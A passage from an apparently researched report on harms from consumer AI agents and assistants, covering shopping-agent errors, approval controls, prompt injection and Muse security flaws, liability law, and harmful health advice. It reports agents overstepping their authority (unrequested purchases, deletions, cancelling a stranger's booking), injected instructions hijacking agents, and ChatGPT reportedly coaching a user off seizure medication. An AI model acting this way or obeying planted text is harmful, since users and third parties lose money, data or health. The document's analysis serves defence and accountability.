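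The article's author now adds a line to his prompts telling the agent to use only the options an ordinary user has and to ask before doing anything irreversible. This would probably have helped Andrew, and it takes little effort. But an instruction only makes a harmful step less likely, whereas an agent without the necessary access can't take it. The author accepts that one sentence won't solve the wider problem.

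ASD advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, to avoid giving them broad access, and to have a person review and approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services are involved. The advice about tasks is the hardest to apply. Few people would have considered a gym booking risky, and the danger came from what the agent could access while making it.

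The loss here fell on the other gym member, but the same mechanism can hurt the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to lower her phone bill, and it does so by cancelling an old tariff that the company no longer sells. The bill falls the next month, but she then finds that calls to her family abroad cost extra and that she can't return to the old tariff.

### How often shopping agents choose wrongly

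These cases don't show how often assistants act without authorisation, but there is a controlled test for purchases. The payment company Visa tested 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal-care appliance. Each model attempted each task three times, for 990 runs in total.

In these tasks, the customer states only part of what she needs. In one, she wants a new television, mentions a brand that a relative recommended and says she has a membership with a supplier. The model has to learn by talking to her that she also has a budget, plays games and needs a particular video format for her family films. If no product fits, the model should buy nothing. It must also have learned enough to justify its choice, so that a lucky guess doesn't count as success.

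The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst passed 28.9%. Of the failed runs, 54% still ended in a purchase, or about 230 purchases across 23% of all runs. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, gives slightly different results, including a pass rate of 56.6% instead of 57.2%, but the difference doesn't affect any conclusion here.

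Models that uncovered more of the customer's needs passed more runs. The five that uncovered the most passed 70.2%, and the five that uncovered the least passed 44.4%. The five models that cost the most to run also did better, passing 67.1% against 50.2% for the five cheapest. Neither comparison proves what caused the difference, because a stronger model may be both more expensive and better at asking questions.

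The results were also inconsistent. The overall pass rate was 57.2%, but a model passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. The remaining 23 percentage points came from model-and-task pairs with at most two passes in three attempts, so at least 34% of all pairs must have included both a pass and a failure. One good purchase is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, even for the same request. Users who watch an agent once or twice and then leave it alone, as is natural, have little basis for trusting it.

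The 23% includes runs in which the model bought something without uncovering every requirement. Some of those products may have suited the customer anyway, so the figure is not a rate of unsuitable purchases. The test covered choosing a product but not checkout, payment or placing an order, which Visa plans to add. It can't show how often an agent would buy something when the user had asked only for suggestions. Visa sells services for agent purchases, so it gains from drawing attention to a problem it offers to help solve.

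Asking for approval before paying is more likely to prevent a purchase like Benning's bikini, which Benning could have refused at a glance, than a badly chosen television. The customer did ask for a television, so the purchase may be authorised and still be a mistake. If the agent shows her the model and the price first, she may well agree, because it is easy to overlook a missing video format she didn't know she needed.

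For now, many people avoid the risk by making payments themselves. In a separate Visa survey, 72% of American consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted one to handle payments. The Paypers' *Visa launches benchmark for AI shopping agents* cites another survey in which half of American adults were uncomfortable with agents using their card details. If this reluctance fades faster than the failure rate falls, the number of wrong purchases will grow even as agents improve.

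### How dots and Duet ask for approval

OpenAI's main protection against accidental purchases by dots is ChatGPT Wallet. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user adds a card once. Before each purchase, she sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The payment network issues a token only after she approves. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so the agent and the shop never receive the real number.

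This order of events makes the approval hard to skip. A misreading may lead a dot to fill a basket with the wrong things, but there is no card number to pay with until the user agrees. The protection doesn't depend on the model recognising that it needs permission. The card also keeps its protections for eligible disputes, though the next section discusses who pays for an agent's mistake.

A purchase can also fail after the user approves it. OpenAI warns that some websites may unintentionally block agents and that fraud systems may flag legitimate orders. A user who approves a train ticket and puts her phone away could arrive at the station without a ticket. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* therefore recommends telling a dot to verify that something has happened before reporting it as done.

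The guide also says that a dot can make approved purchases with payment methods the user has already saved on a shop's website. The shop then holds the means of payment and the network has no token to withhold, so stopping an unapproved purchase presumably depends on OpenAI's own software detecting that the next click will place an order. Instinct's approval reportedly failed in a similar situation. The guide suggests one spending rule for every payment method and adds that a budget is a limit, not permission to buy.

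For other actions, Tom's Guide recommends that users set their own rules. A dot should draft emails but send them only after the user approves the exact wording and recipients, and should ask before it deletes files, cancels services or changes reservations. These rules would have addressed most of the cases above. But they are instructions to the model, and the guide warns that telling a dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict its access.

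According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says Claude Duet asks before it sends potentially sensitive messages, makes payments or deletes information. It needs approval every time it makes a payment or creates an account. The request for approval shows the proposed action, where it will take effect and its content, including any recipients. Even with approval, Duet may not access someone else's account, trade securities or move money between bank accounts. The same rules apply to its background work.

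An automated check assesses whether each action matches the user's intent. It runs outside the model doing the task, mainly so that hidden instructions on a web page can't influence it. It could also catch an ordinary misreading, because it interprets the request a second time. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model, which may well happen when both rely on the same false information.

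Another classifier checks outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. Anthropic instructs Duet never to share passwords, full card or bank account numbers, or government identification numbers, even if the user asks. Duet needs explicit consent to share health, financial and other private information, though an instruction to send it can count as consent. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks may miss sensitive details or flag harmless messages.

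### Trying the controls on the cases

Duet's rule on payments should have stopped the bikini order, if the software counts store credit as a payment. The intent check looks more dependable here, because a request to see alternatives doesn't match an order, however the order is paid for. ChatGPT Wallet would have been irrelevant, since the credit was already in Benning's account with the shop. A dot would have had to rely on the approval that OpenAI requires for other purchases.

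In the keyboard sale, a request for approval showing the buyer's name and the message with Robb's address would have let him refuse before the message was sent. "Yep, I'm here!" is much harder to catch. It contains nothing private for a sensitive-content classifier to flag. The message was dangerous because it was false, and a check could detect that only with some information about where Robb was. Spending controls would not have helped, because Robb was being paid.

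The accident with the photographs shows the limits of approval most clearly. Duet works on a cloud computer, so the same accident could happen only in storage that the user had connected to it. Duet would have asked Davidov before deleting the folder, but if it had repeated the script's mistaken assumption that the folder was empty, Davidov would probably have agreed. The intent check could also have passed the deletion, since removing an empty folder fits a request to tidy up. The approval request would protect the user only if other software counted the files and displayed the number.

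Duet's ban on accessing someone else's account may not quite cover the gym case, because the agent never signed in as the other member. It sent a request that the gym's system would have accepted from anyone. A rule based on sign-ins would miss this, although the intent check might flag the cancellation because it affected a stranger's booking.

Andrew had none of these protections. Duet's approval request and automated check are part of the Duet product, not the model, so they don't apply when someone runs Claude through OpenClaw. The model had the same developer, but the controls depended on OpenClaw and on how Andrew had set it up. An incident record that names only the model would therefore lead readers to examine the wrong safeguards.

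It is still unclear how reliably Duet's controls work. Anthropic's evaluations include scenarios that encourage the agent to exceed its authorisation, internal testers tried to make it act without approval, and an outside firm examined the service with access to its source code. Help Net Security's account of this work gives no failure rates, so it does not show how often the agent still takes unauthorised actions.

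People who see too many approval requests start approving them without much thought, so adding more approval steps does not always help. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely within set parameters, such as a spending limit, a category or a period, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card*. Such limits would cap the loss from any one mistake, but users would still be giving permission before they knew what the agent would do with it, as Robb did with Marketplace. For example, a clothing allowance of $100 a month could have allowed the bikini purchase.

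## Fraud, seller influence and who bears the loss

Nobody set out to exploit the user in the cases above. But when an agent reads web pages and can spend money, strangers can get at that money by planting instructions for the agent or by designing a shop so that the agent prefers it. If the agent then pays for the wrong thing, the user, the shop, the bank or the developer has to bear the loss.

### How planted instructions work

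A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text. Developers label the source of each part and train the model to obey only the user. But the model learns this distinction from examples and nothing rigidly enforces it, so the model can still mistake skilfully written text on a page for an instruction. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to her emails, one of which could contain hidden text telling it to forward her other mail to an attacker.

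The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the assistant is already signed in. What the attacker can gain depends on the assistant's access. If it can only read the page, the worst result is a misleading answer. If it has access to the user's email, it can leak messages, and if it has access to a payment method, it can send the attacker money.

To defend its browser agent, Anthropic trains the model on a growing library of attacks. Detectors called probes screen what the model reads and warn it about suspicious text, and a classifier blocks actions that don't match the user's request, much like the intent check in Duet. The classifier probably helps less when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. If she asked for running shoes and the planted text only changes which shop gets the order, the purchase still looks like the one she requested.

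### What the measured rates show

Anthropic tested its first browser agent in August 2025 on 123 attack cases, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, according to the announcement that Willison (2025) quotes. In 2026, on an evaluation from the same pilot, no attack succeeded against three newer models, even without probes and classifiers. Anthropic retired that evaluation as too easy and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional testers.

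The replacement allows a fairer comparison between generations. Without added safeguards, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5, from July 2026. The November 2025 probes lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%. With the current probes and classifier, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. Fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 because its own actions sometimes kept it from encountering the planted text. The gap in successful attacks per task is therefore somewhat smaller than these percentages suggest.

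The system cards, in which developers publish their safety tests, suggest the same trend but are harder to compare. VentureBeat, citing the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8, reports a 31% hijacking rate for its browser agent before safeguards. The Opus 5 card, published two months later, recorded no hijackings in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software, so comparing it with a figure measured without safeguards would exaggerate the improvement. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't, zero in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

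A rate for one attempt can mislead too, because an attacker can try again with different wording. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% with ten and over 99% with a hundred. The actual rate grows more slowly, presumably because some targets resist almost every attack while others fail quickly. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 was tested in February 2026 on tasks where it operated a graphical interface, the success rate without safeguards rose from 17.8% at one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th. In a Gray Swan test allowing 15 attempts, the rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5%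 for Opus 4.8.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one developer's reports on its own products. In VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had only one injection score, for known attacks through connected apps, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. Much less evidence is therefore available for assessing a dot or Gemini Tasks.

### More victims at a lower rate

The number of victims depends on how many agents encounter planted text and how often the text works. Suppose a million people use agents and each agent encounters one attack a year. At a 17.6% success rate, about 176,000 attacks succeed. If ten million people use agents and the success rate falls to 3.8%, 380,000 succeed. The exposure figures are invented, but such growth in users is plausible given how quickly Muse spread. Criminals also have more reason to plant text when more users have payment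 cards attached to their agents.

Developers and users also let agents do more when attacks succeed less often. Anthropic says its improved defences gave it the confidence to offer the browser agent on every paid plan. Claude can also now approve actions it judges safe instead of asking about each one, though users can switch this off. The added convenience may well be worth the risk, but the user is less likely to be watching when an attack succeeds.

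### The flaws in Muse

In late September 2026, The Information reported that an outside researcher had found a way into the cloud computer where Muse keeps a user's emails and files. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* says Meta responded by making a warning in the app clearer. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company had lowered the flaw's severity rating after first misclassifying it, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. An attacker would have had to get the user to ask Muse about a link to a malicious page and then to click "allow" on a prompt with a security notice. These steps make the attack harder, but people often click "allow", especially when they have just asked for the page.

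In the reported comments, the spokesperson didn't say whether anyone had exploited that flaw. The statement that no exploitation is known refers to a different set of flaws, which the security researchers NebuSec found and Meta patched before the researchers published. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* explains that when Muse exported a specially built web page as a document, the page could run the attacker's code and send out the user's conversations and stored memories. The victim would have noticed nothing, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that nobody was attacked, and Meta's logs would be better evidence.

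NebuSec's attack exploited faults in ordinary software, so a model's resistance to planted instructions would not necessarily have stopped it. Meta also paid a $90,000 bounty for an attack on the model itself, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. In that attack, a web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and caused the agent to do things its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its classifiers now detect that technique and 100 variations of it, but nobody outside the company has validated the result.

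### Selling to the assistant

A shop can also influence an assistant without attacking it. Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that Walmart's shopping agent, Sparky, raised average basket sizes by almost 40% compared with normal browsing. She sees this as a sign that some agents may be trying to get customers to spend more.

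Sparky may lead customers to spend more, but the difference in average basket size doesn't show that it does. People may choose to use Sparky for bigger shopping trips. Suppose every customer spends $50 on a quick order and $100 on a weekly shop, with or without Sparky. If weekly shops make up 80% of Sparky orders and 30% of the others, the averages are $90 and $65. Sparky baskets are then 38% larger even though Sparky hasn't changed anyone's spending. To find the effect, Walmart would have to offer Sparky to a random half of its customers and compare what each half spends over several weeks, after returns. Even if Sparky did increase spending, the extra money might go to things people needed and would otherwise have forgotten.

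Two experiments from 2025 come closer to showing cause and effect. In one, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues sent agents into a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. The agents favoured the top row, though different models preferred different columns. They tended to avoid products marked as sponsored and to choose those the platform endorsed. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could substantially increase its seller's market share.

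Microsoft researchers built a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace, in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly tended to take the first offer they received, so a business could gain more by answering fast than by making a better offer. The researchers also tried false credentials and planted instructions, which swayed some models far more easily than others.

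Human shoppers also favour items at the top of the page. But millions of people may use the same model, so a seller who finds wording that makes the model choose its product can win all their orders at once. Both experiments used older models and pretend money, and newer agents may have different biases. But retailers are already racing to influence what chatbots recommend, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*.

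This kind of harm is hard to detect in a single purchase, because the user gets a working kettle and never learns that a better one cost less. The working rule leaves out missed savings, so many of these cases wouldn't count as harm. They would count if the agent bought something the user didn't need or something that failed. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America also worries about surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set the price for each customer. A later section on the effects of memory covers assistants that recommend more expensive products to wealthier users.

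### Two purchases under American law

Suppose Ana tells her agent to buy a coffee machine for no more than $150. In the first case, the agent misreads the limit and buys a $400 machine from a real shop, which delivers it. In the second, planted text sends the agent to a fake shop, which takes $400 and delivers nothing.

The lawyer Douglas J. Wood told CBS News that Ana would bear the loss if the agent overspent. He argues that she made the agent an authorised user by giving it her card details, and that the card issuer will say she authorised the tool that made the purchase. Kiplinger quotes the head of an identity-verification company making a similar argument, but whether they are right depends on how she paid.

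Wood has a strong case on the first purchase if Ana's card is a debit card. Under Regulation E, the federal rule for electronic transfers from bank accounts, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary adds that the consumer is fully liable even if that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. "Person" covers only human beings and organisations, so an agent doesn't qualify, but that hardly helps Ana. If the agent is merely her instrument, she started the transfer herself. If the person is the company behind the agent, she gave that company her card. The bank can also argue that she benefited, because she has a coffee machine from the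 purchase.

Who bears the loss from the fraudulent purchase is less clear, because the agent made the payment itself. If the attacker had tricked the agent into revealing the card number and then used it himself, this would be ordinary card fraud, and Regulation E would limit Ana's loss if she reported it promptly. As it is, the bank can argue that Ana's own tool paid with valid details, and she can answer that a criminal started the transfer through her tool without her authority. The drafters of Regulation E didn't have such a case in mind. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, expects that payments by agents may create further gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Regulation E implements.

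Ana has a stronger case if the agent used a credit card. Federal law caps her liability for unauthorised use at $50, but a use isn't unauthorised if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that her own conduct led others to reasonably believe she had agreed. If the agent typed her card number into an ordinary checkout, the shop had no reason to suspect a limit, and Wood's argument is strong. But if the payment network had issued a token marked as an agent's and limited to $150, the issuer could hardly claim to believe that she had agreed to $400. The claim that authorising the tool authorises whatever it buys is therefore too broad, because authority can have limits and a payment system can make them visible.

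She can also dispute a credit-card charge for goods that never arrived, even if she authorised the payment. She should get her money back from the fake shop if she writes to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. A dispute wouldn't help with the $400 machine, because the genuine shop delivered what the agent ordered. Someone whose agent spends store credit, as in the bikini purchase, has no card issuer to complain to.

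Ana might try the genuine shop instead. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which software can make a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. The act also lets an individual avoid the effect of an error she made while dealing with the other side's automated system, if that system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. To qualify, she must not have used the goods, and she must report the error promptly and follow reasonable instructions for returning them.

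The rule covers an error "made by the individual", and here the agent made it. But if the shop says that the agent's order counts as Ana's, she can reply that the agent's mistake should count as hers too. The second condition is harder to meet because most online shops show the basket and total before the final click. A court could well treat that as a chance to correct the error, even though only the agent saw the page. The shop's returns policy will probably help her more than this rule.

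Wood adds that Ana's only remedy is to cut the agent off, because nobody can sue a bot. She could still bring a claim against the company that runs it, for instance if the company had promised that the agent would ask before every purchase. But the terms of service may limit such a claim, and few people would go to court over a coffee machine, so in practice she may have little choice but to cut the agent off.

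Card issuers can offer more protection than the law requires. American Express is the only credit-card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger, which doesn't give the terms. A cardholder would need to check which agents qualify and whether a badly chosen product is covered as well as one that is over budget.

### The same purchases in Britain

British law makes the first purchase much easier to undo. A consumer can cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter what she told the agent. She may have to pay the return postage. The exceptions include goods made to order and hotel rooms or event tickets for fixed dates, so the right to cancel doesn't cover some of the purchases people are most likely to give an agent.

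In the fake-shop case, a British bank must generally refund a payment the customer didn't consent to. As in America, the question is whether consenting to the agent amounts to consenting to each payment. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls liability for agents' purchases unresolved, and few of the 100 retail executives surveyed for it felt they had the guidance they needed. Paying by credit card again avoids the problem, because the lender shares the seller's liability for a broken contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A customer can therefore claim for a machine that never arrived.

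Under data protection law, a user may be able to claim compensation, including for distress, if an agent leaks her address because the developer failed to secure it properly, but that law doesn't give her a right simply to return a purchase. Malcolm (2026) writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that developers must build in privacy from the outset and be able to show how they comply. He was writing for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and says it will act against firms that rush to market without meaningful user controls. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. It and the Competition and Markets Authority advise people to start an agent in its most limited mode and to check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing.

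### The banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, NatWest and ING, warned that agents could increase fraud, scams and disputes. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". They add that disputes don't involve everyone responsible. In Ana's first purchase, for example, the agent made the mistake, but the usual card dispute is between her, her bank and the shop, and doesn't include the agent's developer.

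The banks also describe agents that enter card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. For example, an agent that chooses a bank transfer to save $3 on a $400 purchase may give up the user's right to dispute the payment. The banks want to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, and more openness about how agents make decisions. They have a financial interest in this, since they pay many of the refunds and would like developers to share the cost. But disclosure would also help users, because an issuer that knows an agent made the purchase has less reason to assume that the customer chose the item herself.

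Until the rules are clearer, who bears a loss will depend largely on what the user can prove. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* recommends keeping records of the agent's instructions, spending limits and approvals, and relays the Federal Trade Commission's advice to pay online by credit card. In an incident record, the payment method matters as much as the agent's mistake, because a $400 payment to a fake shop may be recoverable if made by credit card but lost if made by debit card.

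## Health, diet and body-image advice

More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to an OpenAI figure in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Most only want an answer, so when a user is harmed, the case usually falls under "advised" or "affirmed a belief" in the working scheme.

A record of a health incident should also note why the advice was dangerous, because the remedy depends on the reason. The advice may have been false, or sound for most people but dangerous for this user. The user may have left out an important fact or misread the reply. Or the assistant may have given her the help she wanted with something that would hurt her.

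### False advice about a medicine

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking lamotrigine, a drug that prevents seizures. Her parents are suing OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication* relays what the New York Times found in her chat logs. Wan had lost her job, needed another by mid-February to stay in the United States, and feared that the drug was slowing her thinking. In January she asked ChatGPT about going from 400 to 300 milligrams a day. ChatGPT called this reasonable and then wrote schedules for cutting the dose further. According to the complaint, the plan cut her dose to zero in about 25 days.

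Four days into reducing her medicine, Wan felt confused while typing. The next day she found herself in bed and didn't know how she had got there. Both could have been signs of seizures, but ChatGPT explained the confusion as her brain returning to its own rhythm and the lapse as a "low-power mode" before sleep. She raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. Some replies told her to speak to a medical professional, but many didn't, even when some of her symptoms were worrying. When she asked near the end whether to start the medicine again, ChatGPT told her to stay at zero.

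The logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but they can't establish why Wan died. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who take their medicine. According to the complaint, however, the drug level in her body was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum, and the doctors in Rosenbluth's *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* said that such a reduction could trigger seizures. ChatGPT's advice may well have contributed to her death. OpenAI had not answered in court when IBTimes UK covered the case. Its spokesperson called the death heartbreaking and said that Wan had used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since discontinued.

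Her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let any user override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice. They argue that medication advice deserved the same hard limit. A complete ban would deprive users of a lot of useful advice, including the warning never to stop a seizure drug suddenly. A narrower ban on writing schedules for reducing a prescribed drug without the prescriber's involvement would block much less useful advice and would have applied here.

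Wan proposed the first reduction herself, but ChatGPT reportedly introduced the schedules that went further. If the allegations are true, the case goes under "advised", with "affirmed a belief" as a secondary category.

### Sound advice for the wrong person

In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was about to close its helpline and directing people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who has had an eating disorder, tried it and reported that it advised her to cut calories and weigh herself regularly. The charity took Tessa offline within days. A doctor might give the same advice to a healthy adult who wants to lose weight, but for someone recovering from anorexia, counting calories and weighing themselves can bring the illness back.

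NPR's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) links the chatbot Tessa's dieting advice to an upgrade. Researchers had designed Tessa to give prewritten replies. In a randomised trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022), Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues found that this version reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a feature that generated answers. Tessa could then respond to more questions, but nobody had checked whether each answer was suitable for people with eating disorders.

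In the survey by Chandra and colleagues, one participant described an assistant giving potentially harmful diet plans to someone with an eating disorder. It is unclear from the published account whether the person had told the assistant about the disorder. If they had, the assistant failed to use that information. Otherwise, it could have asked about past eating problems before writing a plan, which most users could answer in a few seconds.

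### What the user leaves out or misreads

In W Magazine's *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?*, the writer sent ChatGPT two blood results, for iron stores and vitamin B12, with no other information. Both were above the normal range. ChatGPT listed liver disease, blood disorders and some cancers as possible causes, and she panicked for a few minutes. When it then asked whether she took any supplements, she remembered that she took a great many and had had a vitamin infusion two weeks earlier. ChatGPT should have asked about supplements before listing diseases, even though the list wasn't false.

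Missing information can also make the answer wrong. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Zada and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete prompts like the ones people write when diagnosing themselves. Expert and non-expert evaluators both judged only 31% of the 94 answers correct. The researchers didn't follow any patients, so the results don't show how many people such answers would harm.

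The best-known diet case shows how much can depend on the user's exact question. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of salt and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide from the internet in place of table salt (sodium chloride). He then came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had hallucinations, tried to escape and spent three weeks in hospital. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

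That measurement leaves little doubt about what poisoned him, but the doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which the doctors thought probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. The advice was false if he had told ChatGPT that he wanted something to put on his food, but if he had asked only what can replace chloride, he may have misread a correct statement about chemistry.

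When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply also included bromide. It noted that context matters but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know, though asking whether the substitute was for eating would have been enough.

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson referred a reporter to the company's terms of service. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* adds that a spokesperson said OpenAI was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Such training could have prevented the man's bromide poisoning. The terms were less likely to help, because few people read them before asking for diet advice. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the New York Post for sensationalising the case in a headline about dangerous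 ChatGPT advice.

### Help with a harmful aim

Some users ask for help starving themselves. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about eating disorders, self-harm and drugs. ChatGPT gave them a severely restricted diet plan and advice on hiding it from family. When it refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. They also sent 60 prompts repeatedly through the programming interface and classified 53% of the 1,200 answers as harmful.

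The 53% figure doesn't measure how often teenagers receive such answers, because the Center chose prompts that invited harmful replies and judged for itself which replies were harmful. The 1,200 answers also came from only 60 prompts. The test does show that a persistent user could get past the refusals. OpenAI replied that it was still improving how ChatGPT recognises and handles sensitive situations.

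*From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), by Winecoff and Klyman of the Center for Democracy and Technology and Stanford University, identifies seven kinds of risk from interviews with 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders. These include encouraging disordered behaviour, helping someone conceal symptoms, creating "thinspiration" (material that glorifies extreme thinness) and giving general health advice, as in Tessa's case. The study doesn't try to measure how often these harms occur. Its list is useful for coding conversations, because a reviewer who looks only for false statements and diet plans could miss a reply about hiding weight loss.

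On Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots with assigned personalities, the harmful aim can be part of the chatbot itself. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) describes dozens of pro-anorexia bots presented as weight-loss coaches or recovery guides. They provided starvation diets and warned teenagers against seeking professional help. The report acknowledges that it is a collection of anecdotes, so it can't show how many teenagers followed this advice. A teenager who opens such a bot to find a recovery guide has no harmful aim of her own, so her case belongs under "advised".

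### Judging a face or a body

Another participant in the survey by Chandra and colleagues sent an assistant a photograph and received unsolicited recommendations for changing their appearance, so the assistant started the harmful behaviour. When a user asks "What should I fix about my face?", the user has started it, but the assistant still decides how many faults to list.

A user might upload a selfie and ask for a score out of ten. The score has no agreed standard, and a phone at arm's length makes her nose look larger than it is. If the assistant gives her a six and three suggestions, she may try again with different lighting, then a different hairstyle, and ask forty times by the end of the week. A string of nines could keep her asking too. Winecoff and Klyman's experts count excessive focus on the body as a risk in itself, so a reviewer who reads one polite reply at a time could miss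 the harm.

Instead of rating a user's appearance, an assistant could answer practical questions, such as which jacket suits an interview, and avoid unrequested comments on weight or physical features. Some users would miss the scores but lose little. The evidence of harm is thin, mostly expert opinion and individual survey answers, so nobody can estimate how many people who ask for a rating end up worse off.

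### Where the conversation fails

A model that can answer medical questions correctly can still fail to help its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked.

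Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either task.

Some participants left out important details, and some ignored a correct suggestion. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Of two people who described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants using the models scored about 60 percentage points lower than the models alone at naming conditions, but only about 12 points lower at choosing what to do. The models alone were already weak at this second task, so better conversations would not have been enough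 to solve the problem.

Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, objects to studies like this one because the participants only pretend to be ill. Real patients care more about the answer and bring their own knowledge and preconceptions, so their results could be better or worse. Someone with chest pain can answer a follow-up question from what she feels, which a participant with a half-page script can't do, but she may also play down the pain because she doesn't want to go to hospital.

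A larger experiment in China had a better result. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that 2,400 adults without medical training took part between April and June 2025. One group used LungDiag, a chatbot that combines GPT-4o with specialist knowledge of respiratory disease, and the other used web search with its AI features switched off. In the main analysis of 2,176 questionnaires, LungDiag users answered 81.2% of the diagnostic questions correctly, against 54.5% for web search users. They also did better on questions about how urgently the patient needed care (53.4% against 47.1%), but took about a minute longer.

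The Oxford experiment also tested GPT-4o, so a newer model can't explain the difference between the two experiments. LungDiag's specialist knowledge may have helped, and it covered only one branch of medicine. LungDiag also had an easier comparison, because the Oxford control group could use whatever it wanted. Both experiments used imaginary cases, and participants in both still made many mistakes about urgency.

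Evidence from patients is scarcer. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 people used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, but in three cases they added safety information or corrected a minor error. This is encouraging, but with only 100 patients, a serious problem affecting one in fifty could easily have gone unseen. The patients also had an appointment within days, unlike someone who asks an assistant whether to see a doctor at all.

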